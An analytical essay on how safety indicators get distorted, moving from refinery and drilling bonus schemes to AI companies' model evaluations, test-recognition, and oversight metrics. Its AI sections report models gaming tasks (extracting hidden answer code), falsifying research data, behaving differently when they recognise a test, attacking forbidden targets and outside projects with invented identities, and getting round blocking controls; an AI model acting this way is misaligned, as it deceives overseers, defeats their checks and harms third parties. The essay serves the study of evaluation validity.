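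Competition can make a whole industry drift without any single company changing its habits. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, built a computer model in which competitors who score badly on a measure risk being eliminated and replaced by imitators of the high scorers. Practices that raise the score then spread, whether or not they serve the goal. In the model, this corruption levels off at a point that depends on how much of the goal the measure captures and how much people want to do the job well for its own sake. The model contains no safety data, but a similar process could affect contractor selection. Companies with honest injury records may lose work to companies whose records look better, until few of the honest ones remain.

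### When pressing harder does harm

Pressure on an imperfect measure may go on helping, stop helping, or begin to do damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried to find out what decides between these outcomes, starting from a simple formula:

M = G + ξ

Here G is the goal, M is the measure and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. High values of M and G are both good. They ask what happens to the goal when someone keeps only the options that score highest on the measure. The answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the error takes extreme values. If very large errors are extremely rare, choosing higher scores keeps improving results, or at worst stops making any difference. Choosing the highest scores becomes harmful if very large errors are common enough compared with very good results.

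Suppose a company has hundreds of sites, and every site's records are off by a few percent. The site with the best score will be one of the better sites, even if it isn't the best. Now suppose instead that most sites keep good records but a handful conceal nearly everything. The company can still safely treat the better-scoring half of its sites as safer on average, because a few concealers hardly affect so large a group. But a prize for the top 1 percent may go mostly to the concealers.

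In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, the goal has a maximum and large errors are fairly common. Being more selective helps at first, then hurts, until the chosen options are no better than random ones. They suggest that with errors of this kind, even a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal may not justify choosing more narrowly than about the top half. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995, which no safety indicator is likely to approach.

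These results mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is doubtful for safety records because a dangerous site has more to hide. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without this assumption the outcome can be far worse. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study dependence between the error and the goal, and find an example in which an error with fewer extreme values drives the goal down faster. Whether the biggest errors occur at the worst sites therefore matters as much as how common extreme errors are. A company can check for this by auditing its best-scoring sites as closely as its worst-scoring ones.

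### The dispute over pay

Bonuses at BP's Texas City refinery had rewarded cost cutting and low injury rates. The Baker panel recommended that BP instead tie a "significant proportion" of refinery managers' and supervisors' pay to process safety indicators and goals, and do the same with other workers' variable pay.

Hopkins agreed that this would be an important step forward, since BP had measured the leaks at Texas City and let them rise for two years because no senior manager had to answer for them. But he warned that once an indicator has consequences for people, they have an incentive to manage the indicator instead of the danger.

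Hopkins was most worried about measures of activity. A manager can shorten a training course to fit in more people "in good conscience", but knows that concealing a failed valve is dishonest. Hopkins therefore preferred to reward low failure rates, and urged extreme care before putting activity measures into a bonus plan. If a site falls behind with its inspections, he thought the company should first find out why, because the site may have too few inspectors, and cutting the manager's bonus won't fix that.

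His distinction works better for some failures than for others. An instrument can automatically record a tank level above its limit, but a small leak usually enters the records only if someone decides it is worth reporting. A tired operator who wipes up a puddle and says nothing may not feel they have done anything wrong. Paying bonuses for fewer reported leaks could therefore cause the kind of drift in the invented plant, particularly if one worker's report can cost everyone on the site part of their bonus.

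Definitions matter more once pay depends on them. The panel proposed a combined count of process incidents and defined a fire broadly enough to include soot inside a distillation tower and a shorted 120-volt switch, but not a fire in an office rubbish bin. Such a detailed definition leaves less room for dispute when bonuses are set. But it also gives many trivial events the same weight as a serious one, so a site could improve its score by preventing only trivial events, for example by replacing switches.

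Hopkins suggested fitting the goals to what each manager controls. A personnel manager has little direct influence over gas leaks but can make sure that safety-critical jobs are properly staffed. These goals don't have to be numbers. At one company he studied, the chief executive wrote safety objectives for each direct report, then judged their results on a scale from "meets most" to "exceeds all" that determined their pay. A manager can't raise such a rating by quietly reclassifying events. But the rating depends on the chief executive's judgement, which a persuasive manager may be able to influence and outsiders can't easily check.

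The case for safety bonuses is therefore strongest when the measure is close to the danger and recorded by someone other than the recipient. The case is weak for activity measures, because a company can get most of the benefit by having senior managers ask about them regularly. Neither side has a comparison of similar sites with and without bonuses that uses leak records kept independently of the recipients.

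### Transocean's bonuses for 2010

On 20 April 2010, an explosion and fire on Transocean's drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. Oil and gas then flowed uncontrolled from the well for a long time. In its next proxy statement, a document in which companies disclose executive pay to shareholders, Transocean claimed to have "recorded the best year in safety performance in our Company's history".

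Transocean relied on two measures, its recordable injury rate and its potential severity rate. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission asked the company to explain the basis for the claim and how it calculated both figures, and the company agreed to amend its disclosure.

| Year | Recordable injuries per 200,000 hours | Potential severity rate | Deaths of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 34.0 (43.5 by the later method) | 2 |
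| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 |

Neither measure could reflect the scale of the disaster. Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 means about 150 recordable injuries, of which the nine deaths made up only 6 percent. The severity grades for the year's incidents added up to 7,133. Even if the company had graded each death separately at the maximum of 30, the nine would have contributed 270, or less than 4 percent of the total.

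The improvement in the injury rate was also too small to distinguish from chance. The rate fell by 4 percent, but a count of about 150 typically varies by about 8 percent by chance. The bonus plan magnified such variations. An injury rate 10 percent better than the target paid 150 percent of the standard amount, and one 10 percent worse paid 75 percent. Chance could therefore move this part of the bonus from about 80 percent of the standard amount to about 140.

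Safety made up a quarter of the executives' target bonus, divided equally between the two measures. The formula would have paid 115 percent of the target for safety in 2010. On the chief executive's recommendation, the board's compensation committee paid nothing for the injury rate because of the deaths, but it paid the other half in full, at about 134 percent of target. The financial measure paid nothing that year, so safety accounted for more than a third of the executives' bonuses for 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The same committee had cancelled their bonuses after four deaths in 2009.

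Dittrick reports in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* that, after widespread press coverage, the senior executives announced they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. The filings don't establish that the bonus plan affected anyone's conduct on the rig, but they make it hard to believe that the plan directed much attention to preventing a blowout, since a year with one could still score better than the target. The committee's discretion corrected only part of the result. A plan could instead state in advance which events cancel the safety payment, so that directors don't have to decide afterwards whether to pay colleagues they know.

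### Signs of drift and their innocent explanations

Drift often leaves signs in the records, though each can also have an innocent cause. One sign is a fall in minor events while severe ones stay level or rise, since people can more easily leave out a small leak than a large one. Suppose the invented plant had 10 serious leaks in the first year and 12 in the second, and staff reported all of them. The 60 reports in the first year would then include 50 minor leaks, and the 48 in the second would include 36. Minor leaks would seem to have fallen by 28 percent while serious ones rose by 20 percent.

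The plant might also have fixed the causes of its minor leaks but not those of its serious ones. Records from American mines show that minor and severe accidents often have different causes. A rise from 10 to 12 could also easily be due to chance. An analyst can narrow down the possibilities by comparing events that involve the same hazard. If small leaks from pump seals have halved but large ones have not, under-reporting becomes a more likely explanation.

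A cluster of events just below a reporting threshold is another reason to look closer. Suppose a company has to report fires that cause at least $2,500 of damage, and its records contain 30 fires with damage between $2,000 and $2,499 but only 12 between $2,500 and $2,999. If each fire were equally likely to fall in either range, the chance of 30 or more of the 42 falling in the lower range would be less than 1 percent.

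However, small fires are more common than large ones, so some imbalance is natural. People also tend to round their damage estimates, and a control such as an automatic sprinkler may stop many fires at about the same size. The most telling check comes when the threshold changes. If it rises to $5,000 and the pile-up moves there, the cause is the reporting rule and not the fires. Until the threshold changes, someone can compare the estimates with the repair invoices.

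An auditor with limited time could reasonably start with results that exactly match a threshold. Transocean's 2010 bonus plan has an example outside safety. When the company introduced a new computer system, executives earned the maximum for training if at least 98 percent of employees completed it, and the maximum for reliability if the system was available at least 99.5 percent of the time. The results were 98 percent and 99.5 percent. Rounding might explain the match, or the company may have set the thresholds where it expected to finish, but two figures are too few to prove anything.

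The best evidence of under-reporting comes from a second record that different people keep for a different purpose. At the invented plant, maintenance staff record the leaks they repair, whether or not anyone has filed an incident report. An analyst matches the two records by date and equipment:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks in incident reports | 60 | 48 |
| Leaks in maintenance records | 50 | 60 |
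| Leaks in both | 30 | 24 |
| Share of maintenance leaks with an incident report | 60% | 40% |
| Estimated total leaks (incident reports ÷ share) | 100 | 120 |

Neither record is complete, but comparing them shows the deterioration. The method assumes that a leak in one record is no more likely than any other leak to be in the second record, which is seldom quite true. Large leaks tend to appear in both, so the method overestimates the reporting rate and underestimates the total number of leaks. If the bias is about the same every year, though, the change in the rate is more reliable than its level. The fall from 60 to 40 percent is about two standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance.

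Two records can also differ simply because of how events are recorded. One department may count a leak when it starts and the other when the repair is finished, or a new maintenance system may split one job into three. Someone should check a sample of the unmatched leaks before accusing anybody of hiding them.

The easiest sign of drift to spot is a jump when a definition or a reward changes. Transocean's published severity rate rose by 22 percent from 2008 to 2009, but when the company recalculated the 2008 figure using the 2009 method, the rate had fallen by 5 percent. Any organisation that changes a definition can make the same comparison by counting both ways for at least a year.

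A change of reward is harder to interpret because the company can't recalculate the figure using an old method. The fall in BP's closure rate for safety actions, after it stopped earning a bonus, therefore remains ambiguous. A new reward may also coincide with a new manager or a larger budget, so an improvement in the figure may be real. Records alone can't show whether it is. Before changing a reward, a company can have outsiders inspect a random sample of the work that staff have marked as complete, then repeat the inspection a year later. If the reported figure has risen but a smaller share of the work passes inspection, the company has been rewarding a higher figure rather than better work.

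## Using model test results as safety indicators in AI companies

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, and current models can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. An AI company can put a new model through the same dangerous situation thousands of times in a few days, before anyone outside the company uses it, whereas a refinery might test a safety switch once a year. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to add and what to work on next. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

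AI companies rarely have the problem of a refinery with two leaks a year, which has too few events to tell a real change from chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release in September, describes a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued 54,218 tasks from OpenAI employees' work. An automated monitor flagged 34 actions by Astra and 73 by Sol as ones a reasonable user would strongly object to. If the two models were equally prone to such actions, a split this uneven would have less than a one in a thousand chance of occurring. It is much harder to work out what the difference implies about how dangerous the models are.

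### What companies test

Most of the tests fall into three groups. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do great harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. Misuse tests measure whether people can trick the model into giving such help, or hijack it by planting instructions in a web page that it reads. Behaviour tests measure whether it breaks rules or deceives people when nobody has asked it to. These examples come from the tests of Astra:

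| Kind of test | Example | Astra's result | Danger it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | 322 questions on fixing virology experiments | 55.8% correct, against about 31% for a strong human expert | A novice makes a known biological weapon |
| Resistance to misuse | 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads | Estimated 8.5% success rate over 15 attempts (Sol: 27.0%) | An attacker uses the model to steal or destroy data |
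| Undesired behaviour | Office tasks in which a second model has just blocked an action | No attempts to get round the block (Sol: 5%) | The model defeats the controls on it |

A capability score, like the amount of flammable liquid stored at a refinery, indicates how much harm is possible, not how well anyone controls it. The other two kinds are closer to test-failure measures. Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models in similar ways, using automated assessments and specialists who try to defeat the safeguards, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

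None of these results measures the rate of harm in actual use. OpenAI built many of its conversation tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly, and ran them without the extra filters that protect the released product, so the real failure rate may be far lower. But even a tiny failure rate matters if the model is used often enough. In one set of tests, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, Astra followed the higher-ranking instructions 99.99 percent of the time. At that rate, a million equally difficult attempts would produce about 100 failures.

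### From a score to a safeguard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels in each area of danger, High and then Critical, and each level requires stronger safeguards. In biology and chemistry, High means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI judges this with four tests of laboratory knowledge, each with an "indicative threshold" based on how human experts perform. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat it as High.

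A model is rated Critical in biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering process without people. Astra stayed below the thresholds on all four of the current tests for that level. The thresholds are based on expert judgement, including a survey of 14 outside experts for three of them. They are a reasonable starting point, but nobody has shown that the danger changes at those scores.

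For computer security, OpenAI relied on more than question sets. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws, without offering any ideas. Astra broke into a test build after 29 hours, and after another 12 it had adapted the attack to the official version. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach Critical in this area. In response, OpenAI encrypted the model's files, isolated internal work more strictly and extended its monitoring. At first, it gave only a group of testers access to the most advanced security capabilities.

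Anthropic uses different levels under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, CB-1 means a model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 means it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous model.

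The companies' best argument for these tests is that they can err on the side of caution. OpenAI regards its capability results as a lower bound, since better prompting or more time might get more out of the model. It also corrects for refusals. On a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63 percent, below the 80 percent threshold. OpenAI then counted the 16 questions that Astra had refused or only partly answered as correct, which raised the score to 90 percent, above the threshold. If a company adds safeguards because of an inflated score, users face some inconvenience.

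A score above a threshold is a good reason to add safeguards, even if the test is crude, but a score below it is a weaker reason to go without them. OpenAI has to rely on its tests for the Critical threshold in biology to justify going without additional safeguards, so those tests need much stronger evidence of validity than the tests for the High threshold.

A conservative trigger also needs a stated level. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed in November that Anthropic's newest model had not reached CB-2, but complained that Anthropic did not make clear what higher result would have changed that conclusion. Anthropic's approach lets its staff weigh evidence that no single number captures, but it also lets the standard rise a little with each new model without anyone deciding to raise it.

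The same problem arises with a threshold for AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives as one reason for not raising the risk level that internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. thezvi disputed Anthropic's decision that the next model had not crossed the research threshold, citing an outside estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model of roughly similar ability, so it doesn't settle the matter. But a company that wants to be conservative should decide beforehand what to do when the best estimate is just under the threshold and the upper end is well over it.

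In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released that met its High level for AI self-improvement (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

### Safer, or just more capable?

A more capable model gets more questions right, including the questions on a safety test. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far this could explain safety scores. They took 26 chat models and their results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most:

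capability score of model i = w₁ × b₁ + w₂ × b₂ + … + w₁₂ × b₁₂

Here each b is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation among the chat models. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are in the same order, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. They flipped some scores so that higher always meant safer.

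| Safety benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
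| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at an average of 67.5 percent. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA barely differed from tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were strongly correlated with capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

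Their analysis of calibration shows how this can happen through an innocent choice of formula. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. One popular measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two terms, and lower is better:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p × (1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. A model that is always 60 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95 percent sure and right 95 percent of the time. The first term is therefore zero for both, but the second term is 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.0475 for the stronger one. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure based on the first term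 alone.

Ren and colleagues infer from a high correlation that a benchmark probably measures capability rather than a separate safety property. But the safety property could also be real and improve as models become more capable. A model that knows more may well repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits its users. In either case, the company can't credit the improvement to its safety work.

The exact correlations are also out of date. The 2024 sample ranged from very small models to fairly large ones, and a wide range of ability makes correlations stronger. They could be much weaker among a few leading models of similar ability. New training methods can change them too, so Ren and colleagues recommend that developers recalculate them regularly.

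A company can account for the effect of capability on safety scores by comparing a model with others of equal capability. Suppose a company's old model scores 60 on a truthfulness test and its new one scores 72. If other models as capable as the new one average 71, then 11 of the 12 points gained would be expected from its capability alone. A company can also compare the same model before and after a particular kind of safety training, which avoids much of the distortion from differences in capability.

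Some results withstand this objection even without a correlation. After its agents had broken into an outside company's systems in July, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and placed an easier, forbidden target nearby. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none. Success on the hard problems doesn't explain Astra's result, because it solved only 1.3 percent of them and so still had reason to cheat in nearly every run.

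### Whether the test represents the concept

Nobody can measure honesty or dangerousness directly, the way they can measure height. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks, borrows several more specific checks from psychology. Two of these are face validity, which means that a test looks right at first sight, and content validity, which means that its tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. Other checks concern whether a test's results agree with those of related tests.

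The rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests has face validity as a safety indicator, but it can mislead. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would get an excellent score while failing to direct anyone in a crisis towards human help. Anthropic recommends measuring wrongful refusals as well as wrongful compliance. Tests with a single question also lack content validity because, as Anthropic warns, they omit the gradual escalation by which people extract harmful information, so a model may do well on the first message and badly by the fifth.

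Agreement between tests is easier to check with numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the latent factor model, in which each score reflects a hidden quantity plus error. In its simplest form:

score on test j = λⱼ × θ + error

Here θ is the hidden ability or tendency, and λⱼ is how strongly test j depends on it. If scores and θ are standardized and the errors are unrelated, two tests of the same construct should have a correlation of λ₁ × λ₂. Two honesty tests that each have a λ of 0.8 should therefore correlate at about 0.64. Such correlation between tests of the same construct is called convergent validity. If one of the honesty tests correlates more strongly with mathematics tests than with the other honesty test, it lacks discriminant validity, which is what Ren and colleagues' method checks.

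OpenAI's four tests for High capability in biology gave mixed results for Astra. It scored nearly twice the expert threshold on virology questions. On a test of finding errors in published laboratory procedures, it scored 41 percent, or 45 after correcting for refusals, against a threshold of 54. Both tests are meant to represent practical laboratory skill. The discrepancy does little harm when OpenAI uses the tests to trigger caution, but it matters a great deal for estimating how much Astra would help a novice. OpenAI accepts that studies of people working in laboratories might change its conclusion.

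An implausibly low score can show that a test is measuring something other than the intended capability. OpenAI used to ask models which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without telling them that exactly one would. Astra scored 0.0 percent. If a task counted as solved only when the model named the right protein alone, picking one at random each time would have scored about 20 percent. Astra's zero is more likely to reflect how it answered, such as by naming several candidates, than what it knew about proteins. Anyone who treated the zero as a measure of capability would have found it very reassuring. OpenAI has since retired the test for other reasons.

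A test can also lose validity when the company trains a model on something similar to the test, which is a case of Goodhart's law. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker that plants hidden instructions, and tests them with attacks from the same program. On these tests, Astra's resistance rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, so failures fell about eighteenfold. In tests by an outside company, Gray Swan, the estimated success rate of attacks fell about threefold, from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. The two sets of attacks differ in other ways, so training may not explain the whole gap. Both show an improvement, but the outside figure is the safer guide to its size. For some of its other tests, OpenAI holds back an attacker that it never uses in training, which is a good way to check for this problem.

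### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They may then behave better, as people often do when they know an inspector is watching. In OpenAI's simulation of employees' tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of cases and Sol's in 2.8 percent. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it in 41.1 percent of Astra's runs, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting.

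Anthropic looks inside the model for signs that it thinks it is being tested, since it may not say so. An investigator uses tools that interpret the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5.

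cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how recognition changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is the more important number. A model that recognises every test but would have acted the same anyway gives perfectly good results.

OpenAI has tried several ways of estimating the effect:

- It dropped every simulated task in which either model's reasoning showed signs of recognition. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 percent fewer on all tasks. If recognition explained Astra's advantage, the advantage should have shrunk.
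- It asked another model to pick the real version of a task from a pair. The judge took the simulated version for the real one 42.6 percent of the time. A perfect simulation would score 50.
- It had a monitor read the reasoning behind apparently good behaviour and flag cases in which thoughts about grading seemed to have led to it. OpenAI acknowledges that this is an interpretation and can't establish cause.

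The first and third methods work only if the model writes down what it has noticed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitoring written reasoning has become less reliable.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the recognition that nobody sees. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Suppose that Astra always behaves well when it recognises a test and that recognition is otherwise unrelated to its conduct. The rate when it doesn't recognise a test is then:

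observed rate ÷ (1 − share of runs in which it recognises the test)

If the model silently recognises 41.1 percent of tests, the rate rises only to 0.29 percent, but if it recognises 99 percent, the rate is 17 percent. Apollo, which had three days for its work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. The British government's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects, in some cases inventing identities to win their developers' trust. It attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated.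 If it attacked only when it was correctly convinced of this, the results would be weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems. The institute was still investigating this, and noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing harm.

The institute's result also limits what anyone can conclude from the zero attacks in OpenAI's test with the forbidden target. OpenAI warns that the absence of attacks doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary, and its monitors found that Astra often considered whether the problems were deliberately impossible. A failure in a realistic test is fairly strong evidence that a model can fail, but good behaviour is weaker evidence that it won't, and becomes weaker as models get better at recognising tests.

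METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote in June that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. By December, Gray Swan's tests had found that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its tasks in only 0.8 percent of cases, the lowest rate of any model named in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, compared with 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But OpenAI had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than the previous version. The low rate may well be a real improvement, but the score alone isn't enough to establish that.

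A company could give a model the same task with and without clues that it is a test, check that the clues change how often the model recognises the test, and compare its behaviour in the two versions. The difference in behaviour would estimate the effect that Cheema asks for, at least for that kind of task.

### One model, three estimates

METR measures capability by a "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time that a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR counted such runs:

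| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating left no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. The rule for handling cheating also affects how Sol ranks against other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

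Counting cheating as failure gives the length of task that Sol completes honestly when left to itself, but this understates Sol's ability if it could have solved some tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. For someone worried about computer security, though, finding and extracting the hidden code is itself a sign of dangerous skill, and a rule that records only a failure omits that information.

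METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the leading models of the time and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. Using this evidence was reasonable, but a trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump, and the scores came from the company that wanted to release the model. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

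Less dramatic choices can also change results. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. OpenAI adjusts for answer length when scoring HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because longer answers have more chances to earn points. On the hardest version, GPT-5.5 leads Sol by 33.8 to 31.1 before the adjustment but trails by 31.5 to 33.1 after it.

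Such a result can still be useful even though it depends on the rule. If a model exceeds a danger threshold under every reasonable rule, the choice of rule doesn't affect the decision. If it exceeds the threshold under only some of them, a company that claims to be conservative should add the safeguards. It should also choose the rule before it sees the scores, and publish the results under the alternative rules.

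### Questions to ask about a reported score

Someone who has to rely on a model's test results can start with these questions:

- Which decision does the score support? If it is a decision to go without a safeguard, how could the model be dangerous and still get this score?
- How do other models of the same general capability score?
- Does a different test of the same danger, preferably one that the developer neither built nor trained on, give a similar answer?
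- How often did the model recognise the test, how would the testers know if it hadn't written this down, and how much did its behaviour change?
- Who chose the rules for refusals, cheating and long answers, and when? Would another reasonable rule put the model on the other side of the threshold?
- Did the testers run the model with the same safeguards, tools and time that real users or attackers will have?

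## Counting incidents, controls and commitments in AI companies

An AI company can test a model thoroughly and still fail to notice what the model does in use. Much of the work is now done by agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running code and using other software, often for hours and with nobody watching each step. Judging whether a company has its agents under control therefore requires knowing what the company does as well as how its models score on tests. The available indicators include the share of agents' actions that a monitor checks, the number of incidents, how long each incident went unnoticed, staff opinions, and the company's published commitments.

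### Sorting the measures

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics for companies that use AI to develop AI. Their main concern is the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Oversight of research here means the extent to which people understand it and exercise informed control over it. Automation can make oversight harder, because agents produce more code and experiments to check, and staff who no longer do the work by hand may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. It can also make oversight easier, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them more closely than human employees would accept. Chan and colleagues also distinguish the oversight a company could achieve from the oversight it does achieve, since a company with enough reviewers may still skip reviews to save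 time.

This table sorts the 14 metrics and some other measures into activity, test-failure and failure-in-use measures, with extra rows for those that fit none of the three.

| What the number records | Metrics from Chan and colleagues | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | | Commitments in a published safety framework |
| Activity | Researchers' time, including time spent on oversight | Share of agents' actions that a monitor checks |
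| Test failures | Planted sabotage that oversight systems miss; misaligned behaviour in tests | |
| Failures in use | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of oversight; real attempts by AI to subvert research | Incident counts; time to detection |
| Opinion | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Staff views on whether a model could replace a researcher |
| Size of the hazard | AI performance on research tasks, alone and against human teams; computing efficiency; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; number and performance of researchers; use of computing power; computing's share of spending; actions AI may take without approval | Share of research that AI leads; pretraining loss |

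Eight of the 14 metrics mainly concern the size of the hazard, meaning how capable the models are and how much the company lets them do. Like capability scores, they don't show whether the controls work.

The failure-in-use metrics are closest to an accident, but they take more work. To count attempts at subversion, a company has to define them and build a system to detect them. To measure defects, it has to label AI-generated work and trace later errors back to it. Chan and colleagues consider the defect metric the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies. Lists of permissions and surveys about important decisions are easier to produce, so companies will probably publish those first.

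Defect rates can also mislead. If staff review the riskiest work most closely, that work may have the most defects even though the review is helping. A company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning closer or lighter review to a sample of low-risk outputs.

Anthropic has done something similar with past failures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that an automated review by the company's model Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. The checks in place at the time had missed these bugs, so they were probably harder to find than most, but they were real failures rather than ones invented for the test.

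### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The figure that drew most attention came from its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

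Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the measured work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

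Using Claude as the rater could distort the result. Suppose that Claude really led 20 percent of the work, and that the rater wrongly promoted a tenth of the other tasks to AL4 and wrongly demoted a tenth of those that belonged there. The index would be:

0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.26

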